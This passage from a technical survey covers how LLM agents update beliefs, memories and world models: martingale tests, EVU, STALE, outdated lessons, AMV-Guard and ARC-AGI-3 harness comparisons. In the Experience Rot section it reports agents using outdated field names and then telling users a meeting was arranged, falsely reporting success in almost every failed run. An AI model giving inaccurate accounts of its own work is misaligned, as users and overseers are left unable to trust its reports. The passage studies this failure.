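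Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite problem. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments from seven published datasets. In one dataset, the model looked for the best of 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature, testing five in each of ten rounds. The prompt listed all results so far. Different versions of the prompt gave the real chemical names, gave only general descriptions, or disguised the task with unrelated labels such as cars and animals.

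The researchers estimated the models' beliefs in two ways. They had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read the tested model's reasoning and estimate how likely that model thought each option, such as a particular ligand, was to belong to the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from how often the tested model chose each option. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

They used the martingale property to judge whether the beliefs changed too much or too little. A rational agent can expect its belief to change, but the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. If the agent expected the next result to raise its belief on average, it should have raised it already. In the pool example, the agent starts at 0.6. A fast response, with probability 0.62, would raise the belief to 0.87, and a slow one, with probability 0.38, would lower it to 0.16. The average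 is 0.62 × 0.87 + 0.38 × 0.16 = 0.60, the same as before the test.

Over many beliefs, the size of the current belief should therefore not predict the next change. The test fits the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × current belief.

A rational agent has β₁ = 0. If β₁ is positive, strong beliefs tend to grow stronger and weak ones weaker, which the researchers call entrenchment. If β₁ is negative, strong beliefs tend to fall back and weak ones to recover, which suggests that earlier results had moved them too far.

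A second test compares how far the beliefs move with how much uncertainty the agent loses. If πᵥ is the probability of option v, then

movement = Σ(new πᵥ − old πᵥ)² and uncertainty = 1 − Σπᵥ².

For a rational agent, the average movement equals the average drop in uncertainty. In the pool example, both are about 0.24. Movement that exceeds the drop in uncertainty on average indicates over-reaction, because the beliefs are swinging back and forth without settling.

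Errors in measuring the beliefs can make a rational agent appear to overreact. If the judge happens to read one belief too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and the difference looks like a correction. Akke and colleagues solve this by using the previous round's belief, whose error is independent of the later ones:

corrected slope = Cov(next change, previous belief) / Cov(current belief, previous belief).

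In a simulation of a rational agent with noisy readings, the original formula gave a slope of −0.035, which would wrongly indicate over-reaction, while the corrected formula gave 0.002. The correction assumes that errors in different rounds are unrelated, so it wouldn't remove an error that the judge repeated in every round.

Even with the correction, all five models overreacted under every version of the prompt and on all six datasets in this part of the study. A seventh dataset was left out because its mixtures made beliefs hard to measure. The first results moved the models' beliefs about three times as far as later results did, as if the data had replaced most of what the models believed beforehand.

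Despite over-reacting, the models kept choosing combinations close to those already tested, even though they mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning. When the researchers removed the list of results and let the model learn from them only through a statistical tool, its choices became more exploratory, but its performance did not clearly improve.

### Task, model or measure

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. Zhang and Li's agents could answer most questions without the data, but they nearly always followed reversed data once the researchers hid the gene names. The models in the optimisation study knew the general chemistry but apparently not the best combinations. Akke and colleagues also excluded a perovskite dataset because the models seemed to have memorised it, which removed the case where the models were most likely to rely on old knowledge over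 new data.

DERELAB used invented words, so the models had no prior knowledge of them to revise, but each conversation contained the model's own previous answers. The prompts in the optimisation study listed past results, and the researchers don't say they included the model's earlier conclusions. Models may therefore resist revising their own earlier statements more than they resist new data. This would fit the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own actions. No study has yet tested this by comparing prompts that differ only in whether they include the model's earlier conclusions.

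The effect of model choice is less clear. Extended thinking nearly eliminated the bias in Qwen3-32B, and all the beliefs in the optimisation study came from models that reason before answering. But newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, still kept their answers in the reversed-data test.

Both martingale tests would also miss an agent that never changed its beliefs. It would pass because its belief changes, movement and drop in uncertainty would all be zero. In these tests, "entrenchment" means that beliefs grow stronger without good reason, while the problem in the other studies is that beliefs don't change. The over-reaction result still stands, since those beliefs clearly moved. But the tests average over many options, so a model could overreact to most results and still ignore a few important ones.

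### Estimate, verify, update

An agent can also misjudge the result of an action it has just taken. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. One agent saw a knife on the countertop, then decided it still needed to find one and kept searching. The researchers attribute such errors to "belief inertia", in which the agent keeps its expectation of an action's result even after observing a different result.

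Researchers measured the agent's belief by adding a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key is in the box. They took the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word, then subtracted the difference they got when they asked the question without any history. This removed any general tendency to favor one answer.

The researchers applied the method to 100 cases in which agents had overlooked an observation. Before acting, the agents had no strong belief either way about the outcome. Right after acting, but before seeing the result, they had formed a strong and wrong belief about it. The observation weakened this belief only slightly. The agents completed more of the tasks when the researchers told them the true state of the environment. These cases don't show how common belief inertia is, because all of them involved an overlooked observation.

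The proposed remedy is Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU). Before choosing its next action, the agent writes three things:

1. what it expected its last action to do;
2. whether the observation confirms or contradicts that expectation;
3. an updated description of the environment, which replaces the full history as the basis for its next decision.

Wang and colleagues tested EVU on three sets of simulated tasks. When they added it to the prompts of DeepSeek V3.2, the success rate rose by an average of 3.28 percentage points, but by only 0.7 to 3.1 points for an agent that already used ReAct. When they trained two small models to use EVU, the average gain was 10.37 points. The largest gain was on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, where one model's success rate rose from 13.7% to 45.3%.

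Extra reasoning doesn't explain EVU's benefit. On household tasks, EVU succeeded 49.8% of the time, while an agent that reflected several times before acting used more reasoning tokens and succeeded 46.3% of the time. EVU also beat a version that skipped its first two steps and wrote a new description of the environment. With one of the small models, EVU reduced the total tokens per task from 1,213 to 893 because the description is shorter than the history it replaces.

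However, the "estimate" is not strictly a prediction. The researchers describe it as coming before the agent processes the observation, but their equations include the observation as an input. The model writes all three parts in a single response after the result arrives, so it could adjust its stated expectation to fit the result. The study did not test a version that, like ANTE, commits to the expectation before acting.

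### Memories that no longer hold

Agents that keep memories between tasks face a further difficulty, because the evidence against a memory may not mention it. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a benchmark of 400 such cases. In half of the taxonomy, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one. For example, someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as with the broken leg. The researchers placed both messages in a long history of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in total, and asked three questions about each case:

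| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Noticing that the memory is outdated | Does the user still cycle to work? |
| Rejecting a false assumption | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? |
| Acting on the new situation | Can you suggest a commute for this week? |

The best model answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. Models often had access to the new information but didn't act on it, and they tended to accept outdated assumptions in the question. A language model scored the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time.

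Some of the benchmark's cases are more ambiguous than its scoring implies. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The benchmark's expected answer is that the user no longer lives there, but the user could be travelling. An agent that stores probabilities would lower the probability that the user still lives in Portland and ask.

Chao and colleagues suggest checking related memories whenever new information arrives, and built a prototype called CUPMem that does so. If an agent instead waits until a question brings up the old memory, it may retrieve the conversation about cycling without the one about the leg, because only the first resembles a question about commuting.

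### Lessons drawn from chance outcomes

Many agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. If the outcome was due to chance, the lesson may be wrong. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this in 256 invented situations, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

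In each test, a scripted agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed because of a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson about the run, following the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A new session of the same model received the log, the result of the last run and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki registered the design in advance and collected about 90,000 answers from 11 models.

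If the better tool has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs, one more failure should hardly matter, since it lowers the success rate only from 85.0% to 84.6%. But after the better tool failed by chance, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they read a lesson drawn from that failure, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success. The lesson added no evidence to what the models already had, so they were in effect counting the same failure twice.

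Some of these choices may have been reasonable. In half the situations, the log contained no statement that failures were independent, so a recent failure might have meant that the tool was currently broken. In those situations, the lesson's effect was 18.1 percentage points, after subtracting the effect of the failure report itself. Where the log ruled out such a fault, the effect was 4.2 points, and those choices were clearly mistakes.

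Lessons from lucky successes, where the worse tool happened to work, did much less damage. The corresponding effect was 0.2 points, though Nakayashiki warns that this doesn't prove such lessons are harmless.

The chance failure shifted the next choice by up to 35 points in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. In the other five, from Anthropic and OpenAI, the shift was below 10 points.

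Two changes to the writing instructions helped. A note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known at the time reduced how often the worse tool was chosen from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change reduced it to 3.1%. An agent that must write a lesson after every failure is likely to recommend a change even when none is needed. The experiment didn't include cases where a tool had really stopped working, so it can't show whether these instructions would make agents too slow to react.

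### When past success causes failure

A lesson that is right when the agent learns it can also become wrong later. In *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests", and the agent's tool description shows the new name. When the agent schedules another meeting, it still writes "attendees". The service accepts the request but ignores the unknown field, so the meeting has no participants, yet the agent tells the user that it is arranged.

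The researchers tested six models on a calendar, a task list and a mail program. Each agent either had no experience with the service, had completed a similar task on the current version, or had completed one before a change. These are the success rates:

| Documentation | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

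Experienced agents failed because they stopped checking the documentation. When only the documentation gave the field names, agents without experience looked them up in every run, while agents with any experience, current or outdated, consulted it at most 6% of the time. Experienced agents referred to the earlier task equally often whether their experience was current or outdated, so a harness couldn't detect the problem from what they wrote. With complete documentation, agents reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

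The failure occurred whether the experience was in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or saved scripts, and more experience made it worse. Telling agents about the update barely helped. Telling them to read the documentation worked only if the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Checking the stored result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

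The agents' habit of copying their own earlier behavior can also be useful. When the researchers wrote the earlier task by hand and included a step that checked the result, agents copied that step too, and most of the harm disappeared. Requiring a check during the first task might therefore lead agents to check their results in later tasks without being told to. Xu and colleagues mostly tested smaller, inexpensive models, so the size of the effect may differ for the strongest models.

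### Checking a memory according to the action

An agent could avoid many of these failures by checking every memory before using it, but this would waste time on memories that are probably right or hardly matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that whether to check should depend on what the agent is about to do. Suppose it has a 60-day-old shipping address with a confidence of 0.72. It can reasonably send printed documents there, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

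The AMV-Guard system compares the expected costs of going ahead, checking first and declining. In an example with illustrative costs, a shipping address has a 0.28 chance of being wrong, a check costs 1 and is right 95% of the time, and declining to ship costs 10.

| Cost of using a wrong address | Ship now | Check first | Decline |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | **0.6** | 1.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 28 | **5.4** | 10 |
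| 1,000 | 280 | 11 | **10** |

In the first row, the agent would ship even if the check suggested the address was wrong, so checking has no value. In the last row, it would decline even if the check confirmed the address, because a confirmed address would still have a 2% chance of being wrong, for an expected cost of 20. A label such as "unverified" can't produce these different decisions, because it stays the same whatever the agent plans to do.

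Before an action that changes something, AMV-Guard identifies the memories the action depends on and uses details such as each memory's age and source to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. It then runs the check with the highest expected benefit, updates its estimates and decides again. If no single check is worthwhile, it considers pairs, since two checks together can change a decision that neither would change alone.

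The researchers tested AMV-Guard on ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tasks with tools, after altering some of the facts behind the agent's memories. AMV-Guard and a fixed checking policy with the same information both blocked every harmful action and allowed every safe one. AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks and allowed 44.2% of proposed actions, compared with 38.8% for the fixed policy. Always running every check cost more than either and still let harmful actions through, partly because some checks were unreliable and some memories couldn't be checked.

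These results depend on estimates that the researchers fitted to the same kinds of altered facts that appeared in the test. They also transferred a simpler version to AppWorld, where they adjusted its estimates to the new tasks. This version treated everything an action depends on as a single condition. It reduced the resources used for checking by 21.3%, but blocked some safe actions and completed slightly fewer tasks.

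## How much modelling and checking is worth its cost

AMV-Guard weighs the resources a check uses against the harm a wrong memory could do, one action at a time. An agent that carries out long plans and maintains a world model faces the same trade-off throughout its work, when it decides how many actions to run between checks, when to abandon a plan, whether to build or repair a model, and when to stop testing.

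### The price of a check

Suppose the operations agent believes that small connection pools are slowing 20 servers, and it plans to enlarge all of them. If the belief is wrong, undoing the changes will take 3 minutes per server, or 60 minutes in total. Let p be the probability that the belief is wrong, L the loss from continuing if it is, d the chance that a check reveals the error in time, and c the price of the check. The check is worth running when

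p · d · L > c.

If p is 0.1, a perfect 2-minute check saves 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, so it is worth running. If p is 0.02, it saves only 1.2 minutes, and the agent should skip it. A 2-minute check that catches half of all errors is worth running only if p is above about 0.067.

A plan can also go wrong while the agent is carrying it out. Suppose each action brings a chance q that the rest of the plan no longer works, and the agent notices only at its next check. If it checks after every n actions, the checks cost c/n per action. A failure wastes about half a batch on average, which adds about q·w·n/2 per action, where w is the cost of a wasted action. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal:

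n ≈ √(2c / (q·w)).

The table gives the average cost per action, measured in wasted actions, when a check costs half as much as a wasted action:

| Actions between checks | Plan fails at 1% of actions | Plan fails at 10% of actions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Under the formula, the agent should check every 10 actions in the first case and about every 3 in the second. The formula assumes that a wasted action does no lasting harm. Before an irreversible action, the agent should use the first rule instead, with a large L.

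### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and the agent scores points by reaching them before they vanish. A bold agent finished its plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. The world could change while an agent was planning.

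Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had already disappeared. These results fit the formula, in which the best checking frequency rises with the failure rate and falls with the resources each check uses.

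Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the target hole. A failed prediction can also trigger reconsideration. Once an agent has a world model in code, the harness can compare every result with the prediction using almost no computation, and call the language model only after a mismatch. In ARC-AGI-3, nothing changes between moves, so a plan fails because the agent's model of the game is wrong, not because the game changed after the plan was made.

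### Stopping or playing on after a mismatch

Twin and Kepler stop a plan at the first wrong prediction, whereas the harness in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) logs the error and plays the remaining moves. Its agent submits up to 100 moves at once and can include a program that predicts each screen. Differences in the status display don't count as errors. In earlier versions, the agent had separate tools for modelling and moving, and it tended to call the language model again for every move.

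An agent that continues its plan after a mismatch between prediction and outcome avoids interruptions over harmless errors, but if the plan fails at the first of 100 moves, it could waste the other 99. Stopping can also hurt performance, and *Kepler*'s score fell after a set of changes that included stricter guards. The best response depends on whether the mismatch affects the rest of the plan.

### Tycho's model of a game

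*Tycho* gives a precise account of how much of a model has to be right. It describes each ARC-AGI-3 game as a deterministic Moore machine, a system with an underlying state s that determines what the player sees. Each action a leads to exactly one next state:

s′ = δ(s, a).

Each state produces a screen, a set of available actions and an outcome, which is "ongoing", "level complete" or "game over". The levels of a game share the same rules but start from different states. Tycho stores animation frames separately, because the player can't act during them.

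The state can contain more than the screen shows. In the game tu93, a bar of 64 cells shows how many moves remain from a hidden budget M. After n moves, round(64(M − n)/M) cells are lit. After one move, 63 cells are lit, so M could be between 43 and 127. After the second move, 61 are lit, which narrows M to between 43 and 51. The true value is 50. An agent that worked out the state from each screen alone would lose what it learned from earlier screens, so Tycho's program, unlike Twin's, carries the state forward from the start of the level.

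A Tycho model is a Python program with four required functions, which set up the starting state from the first screen, apply an action, draw the predicted screen and classify the outcome. The drawing function can leave uncertain cells blank or return up to five alternative screens. A planner then uses the program to search for a sequence of moves that completes the level.

Tycho's developers prove that a plan that works in the agent's model will also work in the real game if the model correctly predicts the screen, the available actions and the outcome at every step of the plan. Errors elsewhere in the model don't matter, so the agent can limit its tests to rules that affect its choice of plan.

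The plan can include the necessary tests. In one level of the game ka59, the agent had assumed that pistons always extend downwards. It searched all 6,888 states its program could reach and found no way to complete the level. It then guessed that a piston extends away from the surface that supports it, and found a plan under the new rule. The first move showed which way each piston pointed, and the twelfth tested whether a piston could carry a piece upwards through a barrier. Both predictions were right, and the agent finished in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

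### Four policies for building the model

Tycho's developers compared four policies for deciding who builds the program and when:

- **No model:** the agent reasons from the record and its notes. It can run Python but has no world-model program to maintain.
- **Self-built:** the acting agent writes and edits the program whenever it chooses.
- **On request:** a separate builder agent edits the program when the acting agent asks for help.
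- **Automatic repair:** the harness calls the builder whenever the program fails a check, and also at new levels and after lost attempts.

The program fails the automatic check if it reproduces less than 99.9% of the recorded changes, predicts less than 75% of the screen, contradicts a recorded outcome or doesn't run. Only the acting agent can make moves in the game under every policy.

In July 2026, the developers ran each policy once on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8:

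| Policy | Score | Levels completed, of 183 | Correct predictions | Calls to the builder | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No model | 79.07 | 157 | – | – | $6,110 |
| Self-built | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | – | $7,660 |
| On request | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | 147 | $6,510 |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | 1,192 | $9,020 |

A prediction counts as correct if every cell it covers matches the next screen. The percentages cover only moves for which a working program was available beforehand, which was 52% of moves under automatic repair. If missing predictions count as wrong, accuracy falls to 45.5% for automatic repair and 13.5% for building on request. Automatic repair still produced much more accurate models, but it scored 5.43 points lower.

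The repairs used many of the 3,500 model calls allowed per game. Five of the seven unfinished games under automatic repair ended at that limit, compared with one of four under the on-request policy. Some of the lower score may therefore be due to the limit rather than worse play. The agent also made little use of the accurate models for planning, since only 5.9% of its moves matched a plan from the harness's planner.

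A model may accurately predict how things move but not include the goal. In the game sk48, the on-request builder reproduced the observed movements of a gripper and some blocks, but neither agent knew what counted as winning. They tried several goals suggested by the status display, planning a route to each, but had not completed a level after 314 actions. Automatic repair completed all eight levels of sk48, so this case doesn't explain its lower score.

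The ranking of the three model-building policies is uncertain. Building on request beat automatic repair on 10 games, lost on 4 and tied on 11. When the developers resampled the games, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 6.73 points in favour of automatic repair to 16.44 in favour of building on request. Building on request had a clearer advantage over having no model, at 9.42 points with an interval from 3.97 to 15.76. Neither interval accounts for variation in a policy's score between runs. In Rodionov's component study, the version with verification scored highest in every setting, so frequent checking isn't always associated with a lower score.

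The rest of the harness mattered more than the choice of policy. Opus 4.8 scored 4.79 on the same games with ARC Prize's standard harness, and Tycho raised that score by more than 74 points even without a model. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the harness explained very little of the variance in their results, but they compared two simple, similar harnesses.

### The November comparison

By November, newer models had almost eliminated the differences in score. Tycho's developers ran the four policies three times each with two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra, and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. All 16 combinations averaged at least 98.68, and the agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 games. The policies now differed mainly in actions and cost. The table gives the averages for a run of all 25 games:

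| Model | No model | Self-built | On request | Automatic repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 / $26 | 6,623 / $35 | 6,531 / $91 | 6,516 / $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 / $49 | 6,763 / $62 | 6,449 / $161 | 6,277 / $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 / $142 | 8,092 / $146 | 8,247 / $134 | 7,050 / $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 / $164 | 7,234 / $158 | 7,177 / $160 | 6,791 / $449 |

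In game-by-game comparisons, the two GPT models used about 2% to 6% fewer actions under every policy that offered an executable model than they did without one. The two Claude models benefited only from automatic repair, which reduced actions by about 14% for Fable 5.2 and 6% for Opus 5.5 at roughly three times the cost. They rarely built an executable model unless the harness arranged it. In their 12 runs under the self-built and on-request policies, they called the builder once and never used the editing tools on the program. They were effectively playing without an executable model in these runs, although they did write their own search programs.

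Whether saving actions justifies the extra cost depends on how much time or money each action takes. With GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed every game, the self-built policy saved 251 actions for an extra $13, or about 5 cents per action. Switching from that policy to automatic repair saved another 486 actions for $273, or about 56 cents each, though that saving could be due to chance. Paying 56 cents to avoid a move in a computer game makes little sense outside the benchmark, but it would be well worth it if each action were a six-month greenhouse trial, as in SlowLab.

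The November harness also let the agent submit several moves at once. The agent could attach a guard, either a few expected cell values or the full screen predicted by its program, and the harness stopped the sequence if the screen didn't match it. Under automatic repair, 42% to 79% of moves now matched a plan from the planner.

Plans often still worked after a prediction failed. Under automatic repair, 31% to 45% of the plans that completed a level had included a failed prediction. The builder repaired the program, and the agent continued with the same moves. This suggests that after a failed prediction, an agent should repair the model and test the rest of the plan against it before discarding the plan.

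### From $2,986 to about $31

In July, *Tycho* scored 100.00 with Claude Opus 5 and the on-request policy, in 6,641 actions for $2,986. On 18 November, GPT-6.2 Sol with the self-built policy reached the same score in 6,626 actions for about $31.

The cost fell partly because the agent called the language model less often. The July run made about 18,700 calls, or 2.8 per action, while the November run made about 3,200, or one for every two actions. GPT-6.2 Sol also has lower prices, and about 90% of the text it read came from a cache, for which providers charge much less. Since the model and the harness changed together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The cost also varies between runs of the same set-up, which cost $43 three days later, when the model wrote about twice as much per call.

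Agents' spending had reached diminishing returns even in July. The on-request policy had scored 86.57 of its final 88.49 points by the time logged spending reached $250 per game. The logs missed some calls, so the true spending at that point was higher.

### Playing without an executable model

Two systems scored 100 on the public games without writing a program to simulate them. *VISTA* shows the model each screen as an image and stores every frame, including animations. The model can enlarge any part of an old frame or compare frames from different turns. It keeps notes on the rules and predicts the result of each move in ordinary language. It therefore has a world model in text, but code cannot run that world model or check its predictions.

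With Claude Opus 5, VISTA scored 100.00 in 7,302 actions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 99.00, and its developers measured how the score rose as they added each part of the harness:

| Set-up, with additions in order | Score |
|---|---:|
| Official harness with text grids | 13.33 |
| Images instead of text grids | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
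| Notes about the game | 70.05 |
| Stored frames that the model can re-examine | 94.10 |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00 |

Access to past observations added 24 points, far more than the notes did. The order of the additions may affect these figures. Images brought the largest gain in the bare harness. The finished system performed about as well with text grids instead of images, but used many more tokens.

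NVIDIA adapted its agent AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) from speeding up programs for graphics processors. AVO reads the screens as text and has a persistent memory. A supervisor watches for repeated, unproductive attempts and can direct the agent to a new strategy, so the agent doesn't have to recognise by itself that its plan is failing. NVIDIA didn't add a Tycho-style world model because it wanted to test a general-purpose agent.

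AVO scored 100.00 with Claude Opus 5 in 6,624 actions, only 17 fewer than Tycho with the same model. NVIDIA says AVO used about 12% fewer actions than VISTA, based on an earlier VISTA count of 7,542. Against the current count of 7,302, the difference is about 9%. NVIDIA cautions that AVO and VISTA differ in too many ways to tell which part of AVO was responsible.

### Why public scores no longer separate designs

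*Memento 3* (2026), which does use a program as its world model, also scores 100 on the public games, in 7,518 actions. The scoring formula hides differences between such systems. An agent gets full credit for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, and no game can score above 100. In Tycho's November runs, one agent used 8,357 actions and another 6,216, and both scored 100.00. The shortest known route through all the games takes 5,499 actions, so agents can still improve without their scores rising.

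Developers may also have tuned their harnesses to the public games, and the newest models may have seen them in training. Some scores combine several attempts. To get the 98.98 reported for *Schema*, the developers ran Opus 4.8 first, used the stronger Fable 5 to rerun the games that scored below 80, and kept the better result for each game. ARC Prize lists these public-set scores as self-reported on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and verifies them only in exceptional cases.

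### Scores on the non-public games

ARC Prize runs its own tests of models on 55 semi-private games. *Tycho* reports that, as of 22 November 2026, the highest score with the standard harness was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. With the harness that preserves a model's internal reasoning between requests, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100.0% for $4,100 and GPT-6.2 Sol 97.4% for $1,500. Neither harness requires the model to build an executable simulator. *Tycho* tested its four policies only on the public games, so nobody knows whether the policies would differ more on unfamiliar ones.

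The offline competition allows far less computing power. Frieder's entry, for example, ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor. Faisal reports that the winning entry scored 72.56%.

Cutting back on reasoning didn't save money in ARC Prize's tests. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest reasoning effort and 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort. The model probably needed more moves when it reasoned less about each one, and every move required another request. Preserving the model's reasoning at high effort raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost from $40,705 to $18,817, because the model could reuse earlier conclusions instead of working them out again.
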